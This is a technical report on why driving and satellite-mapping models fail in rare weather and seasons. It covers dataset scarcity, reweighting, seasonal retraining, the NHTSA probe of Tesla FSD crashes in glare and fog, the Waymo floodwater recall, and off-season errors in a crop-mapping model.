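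Some of the bad-weather images that a fleet records are never used for training. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a model that generates driving video for simulators, which the ZYT AI Team trained on recordings from production cars. The team's sharpness filter removed about 2% of clips because dirt on the lens or heavy precipitation had badly degraded them. Rain, fog and snow together made up only 6.3% of the data. If half of the discarded clips showed heavy rain or snow, the filter removed about one in seven of the bad-weather clips, including the worst. Removing such clips makes sense for a video generator, which would otherwise learn to produce blur, but a detector that has to work through a wet lens needs them in its training data.

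Labelling is slow because bad weather hides objects from people too. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) describes how annotators labelled the Swiss images that Mahin and colleagues later used as a test set. An annotator first labelled each pixel using only the foggy or snowy image and left unclear areas blank. The annotator then filled in the blanks using the surrounding video and a clear-weather photograph of the same spot, which the researchers had taken by driving the route again. Each image took 3.3 hours on average, so all 4,006 took about 13,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work for one person.

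Cheaper labeling procedures leave errors. Sakaridis and colleagues call the bad-weather labels in BDD100K, an American dashcam collection, unreliable because its annotators used the same procedure as for clear images. Gohari and colleagues drew boxes only around objects that a person could identify, so any pedestrian hidden from the annotator by fog is missing from the labels, and a detector is not penalized for missing that pedestrian too.

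The remaining data often come from very few events. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) has 75 driving sequences, all recorded on three days. The winter extension of the *Brno Urban Dataset* (2021) has 13 parts from four sessions, about three hours in total. In one session, freezing rain almost completely blocked the cameras' view within minutes. Gohari and colleagues collected 1.2 million images, but with five cameras each taking ten images a second, this is only 6.8 hours of driving. Cutting the journeys to and from each route left 4.7 hours, or about 11 minutes for each of their 25 combinations of route and condition.

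Images taken within the same few minutes share the same street, parked cars, light and depth of snow, which makes it hard to tell what a model has learned from them. Yang and Bos also ran their detectors on the Canadian data, where scores again rose with heavier snowfall. However, they had tuned the detectors on half of that data and tested them on the other half, and both halves came from the same three days. Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at Charles River Analytics, told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo should collect "four seasons of data in the Northeast" before it carries paying passengers there. That is a reasonable minimum, but it would include only one winter.

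### What the main datasets contain

*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) has 100,000 videos from more than 50,000 rides, so its snow footage comes from many different days. The weather counts are in the supplement to *BDD100K* (2020). Sakaridis and colleagues made their own count of the bad-weather images in the smaller BDD100K subset that has pixel-by-pixel labels. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) has 1,000 scenes picked by hand from 84 drives in Boston and Singapore. The figure for the Waymo Open Dataset, which was recorded mainly in California and Arizona, is from *SPG* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021).

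| Dataset | Images or frames | Rain | Snow | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 100,000 | 8.1% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 40% |
| BDD100K, pixel-labelled subset | 10,000 | 2.1% | 7.7% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| nuScenes | 40,000 | 19.4% | – | – | 11.6% |
| Waymo Open Dataset | 198,000 | 0.5% | – | – | – |
| ACDC | 4,006 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A dash marks a share with no figure. The BDD100K weather shares in the first row exclude the roughly 11,600 images without a weather tag. Only 181 of the 100,000 images are tagged "foggy".

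Companies' private data also show mostly dry weather. In *ZYT-World*, dry weather still accounted for 93.7% of the clips after the team had discarded many of the common ones. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that 65.9% of its driving samples show sunny or cloudy weather, so at most 34.1% show anything worse, and that 97.7% show few people or none. Combinations such as a crowd crossing a snowy street must be rarer still. Yang and Bos labelled only cars because their snowy scenes contained too few other road users.

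Xu and colleagues measured how much a detector's accuracy can fall in weather missing from its training data. They trained a lidar detector on the Waymo Open Dataset, and it scored an average precision of 56.5 for vehicles on other frames from the same places. In Kirkland, near Seattle, where almost every frame was rainy, it scored 34.7. To test whether the rain or the new city caused the drop, they evaluated the detector on only the dry Kirkland frames, where it scored 56.0. Vehicles had 27% fewer lidar points in the rain. The comparison separates the effect of weather from that of place, but the evidence is limited because only about 2% of the Kirkland frames were dry. That is roughly 400 frames, the equivalent of two 20-second clips.

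### Why training neglects a rare regime

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over all examples. Grouped by regime, the average has the same form as the overall error rate:

L = Σ over regimes (p_r × L_r)

where p_r is the regime's share of the training examples and L_r is the average loss on them. A regime with 1% of the examples therefore carries 1% of the weight. Suppose a change in the parameters would lower the loss on clear images by 0.01 and raise it on snow images by 0.5. The average changes by 0.99 × (−0.01) + 0.01 × 0.5, or about −0.005, so training favours the change. It would do so for any harm to snow smaller than 99 times the gain in clear weather.

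Training programs usually process examples in small batches and adjust the parameters after each batch. If a batch has 16 images and 1% of all images show snow, 85% of the batches contain no snow. Higher loss on snow images partly offsets their rarity. If their average loss is ten times that of clear images, they supply about 9% of the total loss and influence the parameters more than their 1% share would suggest.

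Besides having low weight, snow images can lack variety. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Hawkins that a person recognises a stop sign when only a third of it is visible, while a model may not if its training images never included partly covered signs. A thousand snow images from three storms may contain no such sign, and giving those images more weight wouldn't add one.

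### Giving the rare regime more weight

A developer can show the program each rare image more often (oversampling) or give it more weight in the loss, and on average the two have the same effect. To raise snow from 1% to 20% of the total weight, each snow image must count about 25 times as much as a clear one. Any wrong label on a snow image then also counts 25 times as much. Discarding common images avoids the repetition but wastes data. A dataset with 6.3% bad weather would have to shrink by 87% to reach an even split between bad and clear weather.

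Yu and colleagues tested how the mix of training images affects a detector, using three sets of 30,000 images each. The scores are average precision, averaged over IoU thresholds.

| Training set | Tested on daytime images | Tested on dawn, dusk and night images |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime only | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Dawn, dusk and night only | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 |

About 53% of BDD100K's images are from daytime. Replacing nearly half of the daytime images with darker ones lowered the detector's score by 1.1 points by day and raised it by 2.4 points at other times. On dark images, the detector trained on the mixed set also scored higher than the one trained only on dark images, though by a margin small enough to be noise. Daytime images evidently help a detector a good deal at night, so a training set for rare conditions should include other conditions too.

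A stricter method minimises the loss of whichever regime is currently worst. After each step, it multiplies each regime's weight by exp(η × L_r), where L_r is the regime's loss and η sets how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With η = 1, equal starting weights, and losses of 0.2 on clear images and 0.8 on snow, the weight of snow rises from 50% to 65% in one step.

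This method has trouble with conditions in which no model can do well. Images taken through an iced-over lens keep a high loss whatever the model learns, so they would end up with nearly all the weight. Developers have to exclude them or subtract the loss that even the best model would have. A large network can also memorise its few snow images. Its training loss on snow then falls to almost nothing and the method stops giving snow extra weight, while errors on new snow images remain common.

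### Adding new images

ACDC provides the clearest evidence of what new bad-weather images achieve. Sakaridis and colleagues compared DeepLabv2, an older network, trained on Cityscapes, a collection of clear daytime images from German cities, with the same network trained on 100, 200 or 1,600 labelled ACDC images. They measured mean IoU (mIoU), which averages IoU over 19 classes such as road, person and sky. The network trained on Cityscapes scored 38.0 on their bad-weather test images.

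| Bad-weather training images | mIoU | Labelling time | Points gained per extra 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Cityscapes only) | 38.0 | 0 | |
| 100 | 47.1 | 330 hours | 2.8 |
| 200 | 49.3 | 660 hours | 0.7 |
| 1,600 | 55.3 | 5,280 hours | 0.13 |

Adding the first hundred images improved performance more than adding the last 1,400, and more than any of the eight methods tested for adapting a model with unlabelled images. Most of those methods did not outperform the Cityscapes model.

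The choice of network mattered much less than the data. HRNet, the strongest network in the comparison when trained on ACDC, scored only 35.3 on the bad-weather images after training on Cityscapes alone, worse than DeepLabv2. Trained on both datasets, it scored 74.8. Its clear-weather score was 81.2, against 80.4 for the version trained on Cityscapes alone, which suggests that adding bad-weather images need not make a model worse in clear weather.

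Training on images of one kind of bad weather also improves performance in others. DeepLabv3+, a newer version of DeepLabv2, scored 42.0 on snow after training on clear images and 70.5 after training on snow. Training only on rain gave a score of 63.5, which closed about three quarters of that gap.

All these gains are probably somewhat larger than a car fleet would get. The ACDC training and test images were taken in Switzerland with one camera model, while the Cityscapes images were taken in a different country with a different camera, so part of the gain comes from learning what Swiss streets look like through that camera. Sakaridis and colleagues also split the images by place, not by day, so the same snowfall may appear in both training and test images.

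### One model for all weather, or several

A developer can train a separate model for each condition and switch between them. *AW-MoE* (2026) argues that data differ so much between types of weather that no single model can perform at its best in all of them. It proposes a mixture of experts, a detector with several specialised sub-networks and a component that recognises the weather and chooses among them. It reports that this design adds almost no running time.

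Sakaridis and colleagues found the opposite in camera images. They trained each of four networks separately on fog, night, rain and snow, and then on all four conditions together. Joint training gave better results in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The jointly trained HRNet scored 76.3 on snow, against 70.2 for the version trained on snow alone, and 75.0 overall, against 70.9 for the single-condition versions. This was despite the researchers telling the system which condition each image came from when they tested the single-condition versions, information a car would lack. But each single-condition version was trained on 400 images and each joint version on 1,600. With so little data, the benefit of sharing images between conditions outweighs any conflict between them.

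A company with a million snow images might get a different result, and a mixture of experts can still share most of its network. But a company with so few snow images needs a model that shares what it learns across conditions. Waymo says it is building one system for all conditions. Satellite mapping has also moved from many locally tuned models to single global ones, according to *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026). The paper counts a mismatch between training data and the data a model later processes among the most serious mistakes in the field.

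### Labels from a larger model

If too few images are labelled, a large model can label more. Gohari and colleagues labelled images offline with SAM3, which is too slow to run in a car. They kept two images a second from each camera, 156,345 in all, and set aside the 750 that people had labelled. SAM3 drew boxes on the rest. They then fine-tuned YOLOv8, an existing model, by training it further on the SAM3-labelled images, and tested it on the 750 images labelled by people.

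| Condition | YOLOv8 before | YOLOv8 after | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 24 combinations | 34.2 | 50.2 | 56.1 |
| Highway, fog | 16.8 | 45.5 | 55.7 |
| Residential streets, direct sunlight | 27.0 | 59.7 | 60.4 |

The small detector closed 73% of its gap to SAM3 with no change to its structure or speed. In a foggy campus scene, it also avoided an error by SAM3, which drew a box around a vehicle that was not there.

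The improvement is large, but it is unclear how much of it comes from learning about weather. The original YOLOv8 was trained on general photographs, so fine-tuning also adapted it to street scenes and to these particular cameras. Fine-tuning a second model on only the clear daytime images would have shown how much this adaptation contributed. The researchers also kept the 750 test images out of the training data, but not other images from the same drives. The training data could therefore include an image taken half a second before a test image, with the same cars in nearly the same positions. A fair test would use drives from another day, and preferably another winter.

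SAM3's errors also limit the method, especially on unlit highways. When it misses a car, the car gets no box, and YOLOv8 learns to treat that part of the image as background. Auto-labelling is therefore most useful where a large model can still detect the objects, and people have to label the rest. If nobody has recorded the conditions, there is nothing to label, and developers use generated weather images instead.

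### Losing last winter

A company can collect good winter data and still lose the benefit through its retraining schedule. Retraining on recent data makes sense because streets, vehicles and sensors change. Suppose a fleet records the same number of images every month, and snow appears in 10% of the images from December, January and February and in none from the other months. On the first of each month, the developer trains a new model on images from the previous six months.

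| Training date | Months in the training data | Snow share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | September to February | 5.0% |
| 1 June | December to May | 5.0% |
| 1 July | January to June | 3.3% |
| 1 August | February to July | 1.7% |
| 1 September | March to August | 0% |
| 1 December | June to November | 0% |
| 1 January | July to December | 1.7% |

The model's training data contain the most snow in spring, when it is no longer needed, and none when snow arrives in December. Testing on the latest month doesn't reveal the problem, because the November test images contain no snow either. The November score may even rise as the model becomes better suited to autumn.

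Starting each month from the previous model's parameters doesn't solve the problem. When the snow share is zero, p_r in the loss formula is zero, so training favors any change that improves summer performance, however much it harms performance in snow. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. How fast a detector forgets depends on its size and on how far each round of training moves its parameters, so the time of year is enough to predict when the risk is highest but not how many errors will follow. The joint training on Cityscapes and ACDC suggests that a network can handle both kinds of weather if it keeps training on both.

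If nine months pass between the last snow of one winter and the first snow of the next, a training window of nine months or less contains no snow when winter starts. A 12-month window always contains the equivalent of one winter, but that winter may have been mild. It also dilutes snow to 2.5% of the images in this example.

A better solution is to keep a permanent archive of data from rare conditions and add it to every training run, whatever period the rest of the data covers. Storing data is cheap compared with sending cars out into another blizzard. The archive becomes dated as sensors change, however. Waymo's sixth-generation cars, which the company designed for severe winters, carry different sensors from the fifth generation, so the older cars' recordings of snow will not quite match what the newer sensors record.

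## Road vehicles in service: glare, fog and floods

Two American cases of cars in service failing in bad weather have long public records because the companies had to answer to NHTSA. In the first, nine Teslas crashed in glare, fog or dust while driver-assistance software was steering. In the second, Waymo robotaxis drove into floodwater or stopped in front of it and held up traffic.

### How the Tesla case came to light

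Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In mid-2021 Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It then deployed a degradation detection system meant to recognise when the cameras have become unreliable and warn the driver.

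| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla with FSD engaged kills a pedestrian |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the fatal crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts work on an update to degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens an investigation covering 4 crashes and 2.4 million vehicles |
| April 2025 | Tesla says a new "photon-counting" method eliminates the effect of glare |
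| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the investigation, which now covers 9 crashes and 3.2 million vehicles |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 further questions |
| 23 September 2026 | Extended deadline for eight of the answers |

The case began with crash reports that carmakers must file with NHTSA. Four of them described Teslas that crashed with FSD engaged after entering an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened and began work on the update the day after filing that report. The timing makes a link between the report and the update likely, though NHTSA does not claim that one led to the other.

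By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. It learned of seven from the mandatory reports or the press and two from Tesla, and none from a driver's complaint.

### The alleged defect

In October 2024 NHTSA described the problem broadly, as a failure of FSD's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to poor visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed the alleged defect to degradation detection, which it suspects of failing "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". Any camera loses sight of objects in thick enough fog or direct sun. Under the narrower description, a car that misses an obstacle in fog is defective only if its software doesn't notice that the cameras can't see or doesn't warn the driver in time.

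In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to recognise common conditions that were impairing its cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

An alert immediately before a crash is almost useless, as a short calculation shows. A driver who needs a reaction time t_r and then brakes at a deceleration a can stop short of a stationary obstacle only if the alert comes at least

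t = t_r + v / (2a)

before the car would reach it, where v is the car's speed. At 100 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking on a dry road (7 m/s²), that is 3.5 seconds. If the alert comes two seconds ahead, the driver brakes for the last 14 m and hits the obstacle at about 86 km/h. A driver who has been looking at a phone will take longer than 1.5 seconds.

### Tesla's estimate, its photon-counting claim and the missing crashes

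Tesla told NHTSA that its update to degradation detection "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is Tesla's assessment of its own product, and affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it. Even if the update had prevented all three, the other six would still have happened. More than 20 months after Tesla started work on the update, NHTSA still did not know when the company had released it or which cars had it. The agency also suspected that the updated version had the same fault as the original.

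Tesla's other response to glare is a camera technique. A companion report with the same title, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), closed the first stage of the investigation and refers to an April 2025 earnings call on which Tesla said that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The phrase probably means that the driving network receives the camera sensor's raw readings instead of a picture that a processor has compressed for human eyes. Raw readings typically have 4,096 or more brightness steps, against 256 in an ordinary image, so they can preserve detail near the sun that the ordinary image loses. They can't help once a pixel has reached its maximum. Even if Tesla's claim is correct, it covers only glare, and the cars also crashed in fog and airborne dust, which raw readings don't remove.

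The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA was also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

A fair comparison with people driving without FSD, who also crash in fog, needs a crash rate. The count alone, nine or even fifteen crashes among 3.2 million cars, may seem small. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many miles its cars drove each month in each mode, such as FSD or manual driving, but not in what weather. It will be able to calculate crashes per FSD mile, but not per FSD mile in fog or glare. If cars drove a billion miles on FSD and 0.1% of those miles were in blinding conditions, nine crashes in those conditions would be nine per billion FSD miles overall but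 nine per million in blinding conditions.

Knowing the rate would show whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver, but not whether the warning works, and the alleged defect is in the warning.

### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 questions, and several of them show what the investigators suspect.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for every email, test record and meeting note connected with "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had already handed over. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a case for radar, but NHTSA's letter doesn't describe the contents, so the document is weak evidence in the dispute over cameras and sensor fusion.

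In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made these changes and what tests it ran on their effect. Without a chime, a driver who is watching the road, as Tesla requires, can miss the alert, and a driver watching neither the road nor the screen will miss it. One argument for quieter alerts is that drivers learn to ignore a chime that sounds too often for no reason. NHTSA has also asked what Tesla did to reduce false detections of poor visibility, and whether the system then missed real poor visibility more often.

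The agency has asked how many alerts each car gave before its crash, sorted into visual, visual with sound, and "non-driver facing". The last category matters because it could show that a car's software detected degraded cameras but did not warn the driver, which would be much easier to fix than a failure to detect the problem.

NHTSA has also asked Tesla for the data behind both versions of the detector, which Tesla calls the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. The request covers the size of the training, validation and test sets and the number of examples in each that show fog, glare or airborne dust. These counts could show whether scarce data explain the failures. Tesla must also state how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. If it has never measured this, it must explain how it expects performance to differ.

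Fifteen more items are questions about whether quoted public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, are accurate. In one statement, Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, writing that it "can operate in all conditions".

These statements bear on Tesla's strongest defence, that FSD requires a person to supervise it and that a person can see fog and glare through the windscreen. Tesla's website does say, in smaller print at the foot of the page, that FSD needs active supervision. The defence would be convincing if drivers could tell when the cameras were failing, but they mostly can't. The sun may blind a camera behind the mirror while a driver with the visor down sees well enough, and if the car keeps its speed and lane, the driver has no sign that it has stopped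 detecting the vehicle ahead. The warning is meant to alert drivers to such failures. A driver who has read that FSD works in a whiteout also has less reason to suspect one.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. It asked for six more weeks on eight questions, including those about "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the alerts, and NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). NHTSA had also given Tesla extra time on the first set of questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE24031-01*, 2024). An incomplete or late answer can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

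By early December 2026, neither Tesla's answers nor a recall had become public. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep their answers confidential, so Tesla may still have met the deadline. The investigation is now at the engineering analysis stage, a step the agency must take before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

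### The Waymo flood recall

Waymo's recall came much faster. On 20 April 2026, the day its empty car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, the company restricted where and when its cars could drive. Four days later its Safety Board decided on a recall, according to the filing with NHTSA. The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles in the fleet that could drive without a person at the wheel.

Waymo said the defect occurs on higher-speed roads, where its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable. The form's field for the cause is blank. One plausible reason for slowing instead of stopping is that most water on roads is shallow, and a car that stops in a lane on a 40 mph road may be hit from behind. If the designers reasoned this way, slowing was a compromise that doesn't work when the water is deep.

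As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving in more of the conditions that raise the risk of meeting a flooded higher-speed road. Because Waymo owns the whole fleet, it could apply the limits to every car that day, without contacting owners or bringing cars into a workshop.

Tesla can also update its cars remotely, yet for more than 20 months NHTSA could not determine which cars had the new degradation detection. The comparison makes Waymo look slightly better than it should, because Waymo had only restricted its cars, not improved them.

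Waymo has taken much longer to develop the permanent remedy. On 11 May, NHTSA noted that the remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). Waymo told TTNews that it was working on "additional software safeguards" and refining its operations in intense rain. No amended report was publicly known by early December.

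### Atlanta, a month later

Despite the interim limits, an empty Waymo got stuck in a flooded road during a storm in Atlanta on 20 May, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported that the water came almost up to the headlights.

Waymo said that the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", while local news reports described it driving through the flooded street before getting stuck for about an hour. *Waymo expands pause to four cities as robotaxis keep driving into floods* (O'Kane, 2026) gives both accounts, which are compatible if the car stopped only once it was in the water. Rachel Knudsen, a passenger in another Waymo in Atlanta, told a local television station that her car passed one pool and then hit a second without slowing as much as she had expected (The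 Washington Times, 2026).

The Atlanta incident resembles the one in San Antonio and happened after the whole fleet had received the limits. It is unclear whether the limits covered that street, because the recall concerned only higher-speed roads. Limits based on weather and maps also depend on timely forecasts and on maps that list where water collects. They can fail when a storm arrives suddenly or when a blocked drain floods a street that has never flooded before.

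Waymo then resorted to pausing service across whole cities. San Antonio had been without service since late April. In May the company also paused in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and then in Nashville, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. In Austin, Dallas and Houston it acted on the forecast, before any incident had been reported there. Pausing a whole city doesn't require an accurate flood map, but it also stops cars on the many streets that stay passable.

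### San Francisco in November

Waymo had already suspended rides in San Francisco in December 2025, telling customers that the reason was a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

Waymo paused its Bay Area robotaxi service on 18 November 2026 after its cars had already run into trouble in a storm. The company said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, according to an incident registry entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026). At about 10:20 that morning, water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street and had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A witness who filmed the scene wrote that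 the car was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Several other Waymos had apparently stalled on the same street, and another was out of action at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

At the same hour a passenger, Edward Frazer, posted that he had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo between North Beach and Mission Bay, two districts a few miles apart. The car had pulled over more than ten times at flooded streets, and he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. He guessed that too many people were calling at once. If he was right, the storm overloaded the staff as well as the cars. A support team large enough for an ordinary day can be too small when many cars need help at once.

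Waymo paused the service at around 11 a.m. It had already cut the size of the fleet, which lowered the number of cars that could get stuck but not each remaining car's chance of getting stuck.

Five days later, Waymo acted before the rain, pausing its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November with no end date (Barmann 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had announced on Sunday night that the company had agreed to stop ahead of heavy rain and king tides (St. Clair 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Tide tables list king tides, the highest of the year, long in advance. They make street flooding worse because storm drains empty slowly into a high sea.

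### Perception failures and decision failures

The incidents call for different repairs, depending on whether the software misread the scene or read it correctly and chose badly.

| Incident | What the software had recognised | What the car did | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla crashes with no alert | Apparently not that its view was impaired | Drove on | Perception, unless the software withheld an alert |
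| Tesla crashes with a late alert | That its view was impaired, but perhaps too late | Warned the driver just before impact | Perception or decision, depending on when it knew |
| San Antonio, April 2026 | Water that might be impassable | Slowed and drove in | Decision |
| Atlanta, May 2026 | Not public | Entered the water and got stuck | Unknown |
| Oak Street, November 2026 | Water, to judge by where it stopped | Stopped in a lane that others could use | Decision, or a poor estimate of depth |

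San Antonio is the clearest case of a failure in the car's response to a hazard it had detected. The car had already flagged the water, so more training images of floods would not have helped, but a different rule for what to do next might have. For Tesla, the evidence points mostly to perception. In several crashes, FSD failed to detect both the vehicle ahead and its own reduced ability to see. The logs that NHTSA has requested could show that some of these crashes were response failures instead.

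The flood cases are harder to sort, because a car that recognises water but can't tell 5 cm from 50 cm has to choose under uncertainty, and it can go wrong in both directions. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, C_w the harm of driving into deep water, and C_s the harm of stopping when the road is passable. Driving on is the better choice only if

p × C_w < (1 − p) × C_s

so the car should stop whenever p exceeds C_s / (C_s + C_w). If being swept away is 200 times as bad as blocking a lane without need, the threshold is about 0.5%. On a stormy morning, nearly every sheet of water whose depth is unknown will be above that, and a car that follows the rule will stop again and again, much as Frazer's did.

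If a fleet meets 1,000 flooded stretches of road and 20 are too deep to drive through, cars that never stop will enter deep water 20 times, and cars that always stop will do so unnecessarily 980 times. Cars with a rough depth estimate that recognises 90% of the deep stretches and wrongly classifies 10% of the shallow ones as too deep will enter deep water twice and stop unnecessarily 98 times. Better information about depth reduces both errors, whereas moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

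The harm done by a needless stop also varies far more than a single value of C_s allows. A stop delays one passenger on an empty side street, but in the last passable lane of a main road during a flood it delays everyone behind, possibly including an ambulance. On a fast road it risks a rear-end collision. Pulling over disrupts traffic much less than stopping in the lane, so the Oak Street car would have done less harm if it had pulled over to the kerb, even with the same uncertainty about the water.

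The change from driving in at San Antonio to stopping short in San Francisco may mean that Waymo had made its cars more cautious in the meantime, but both behaviours could have existed all along. The recall concerned higher-speed roads, whereas San Francisco's streets are mostly slow, and Waymo never said that its cars failed to stop on slow roads.

Human drivers misjudge floodwater too. Barmann reported that firefighters rescued two people from stranded cars in San Francisco on 18 November. But those drivers made separate mistakes, and others on the same street may have turned round. A fleet that follows one rule repeats the same mistake wherever the same conditions arise, which is why an incident involving one car in San Antonio led to the recall of 3,791.

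## Satellite maps made outside the season of training

Seasonal errors are easier to avoid in satellite maps than in driving, because map-makers can choose the dates of their images, while cars have to operate in whatever weather they meet. They are also easier to overlook, because an error in a crop map does not cause a crash.

### What the year does to a satellite image

Most land changes colour several times a year as plants grow, flower, ripen and lose their leaves. The yearly timing of these stages is called phenology. In the American Midwest, winter wheat is green in April, when corn fields are still bare soil. By early July the wheat is ripe and the corn is green. On a single date, a wheat field can look like a pasture or a corn field like a soybean field, so crop maps usually use several images from across the season.

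Leaf fall also matters when mapping things other than plants. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (Romaszewski, Drejer and colleagues, 2026) compares the light that a roof and a deciduous forest reflect in March, July and October. The roof's reflectance hardly changed, while the forest reflected far more near-infrared light in July. Buildings therefore stand out against summer greenery but not against bare winter ground.

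The height of the sun decides how much of the land lies in shadow. A building of height H casts a shadow of length

L = H / tan h

where h is the sun's height above the horizon. At Warsaw's latitude (52.2° north), the noon sun stands 61° high in late June and 14° high in late December, so the shadow of a 10 m building grows from 5.5 m to 39 m. Sentinel-2, a group of European satellites whose images are free, has pixels 10 m wide at best. The June shadow covers half a pixel and the December shadow nearly four. Sentinel-2 passes over Warsaw a little before solar noon, when the shadows are slightly longer still, about 6 m and 41 m.

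Flat ground at that latitude also receives 3.5 times as much direct sunlight at noon in June as in December. Software that converts brightness into reflectance corrects for the difference but multiplies the noise too.

Snow and cloud are both white in visible light, so programs tell them apart mainly in the shortwave infrared, where snow is dark and most clouds are bright. High clouds made of ice crystals are also fairly dark there, so the test sometimes fails. Mistaking snow for cloud discards good winter images, and the opposite error keeps cloudy ones. Many map-makers avoid the problem by rejecting both, which leaves few snowy images for training or testing.

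Radar satellites such as Europe's Sentinel-1 work at night and through cloud, but the strength of their echo depends on how wet the ground and the plants are. Rainy seasons and thaws therefore change radar images, just as leaf fall changes optical ones.

### A crop model given the wrong dates

The off-season failure at Kearney, Nebraska, was one of eight that Kolluru and colleagues reported in October 2026 for the Prithvi crop model. The model has about 600 million parameters, and its developers fine-tuned it on roughly 5,000 samples of American imagery. It uses three images of the same place from different dates to sort 30 m pixels into 13 classes, including corn, winter wheat, forest and open water.

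Each of the eight tests used two sets of three images of the same place in the same year. One set follows the local growing season, and the other falls outside it. Both are scored against the same reference map. Each cell below gives the in-season value first and the off-season value second.

| Site | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error (ECE) | Dropout entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 0.844 → 0.359 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.004 → 0.401 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
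| Urbana, Illinois | 0.761 → 0.102 | 0.78 → 0.57 | 0.027 → 0.463 | 0.68 → 1.24 |
| Wichita Falls, Texas | 0.688 → 0.559 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.030 → 0.076 | 1.05 → 1.12 |
| Dimmitt, Texas | 0.455 → 0.229 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.113 → 0.295 | 1.26 → 1.36 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.690 → 0.433 | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.059 → 0.185 | 0.77 → 1.09 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 0.430 → 0.187 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.187 → 0.423 | 1.10 → 1.17 |
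| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 0.562 → 0.532 | 0.59 → 0.56 | 0.032 → 0.028 | 1.14 → 1.32 |
| Rainy River, Ontario | 0.642 → 0.477 | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.025 → 0.129 | 0.90 → 1.21 |

Accuracy fell at all eight sites, from an average of 0.63 to 0.36, while average confidence fell only from 0.68 to 0.61. Calibration error rose at every site except Thizy, where accuracy fell by only three points. Thizy and Wichita Falls probably lost the least accuracy because their off-season dates were the closest to the growing season.

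Pixels that the model got wrong with a confidence of at least 0.5 made up 12% of the scene at Thizy and 51% at Kearney and Urbana. At Kearney, they accounted for about four in five of all wrong pixels.

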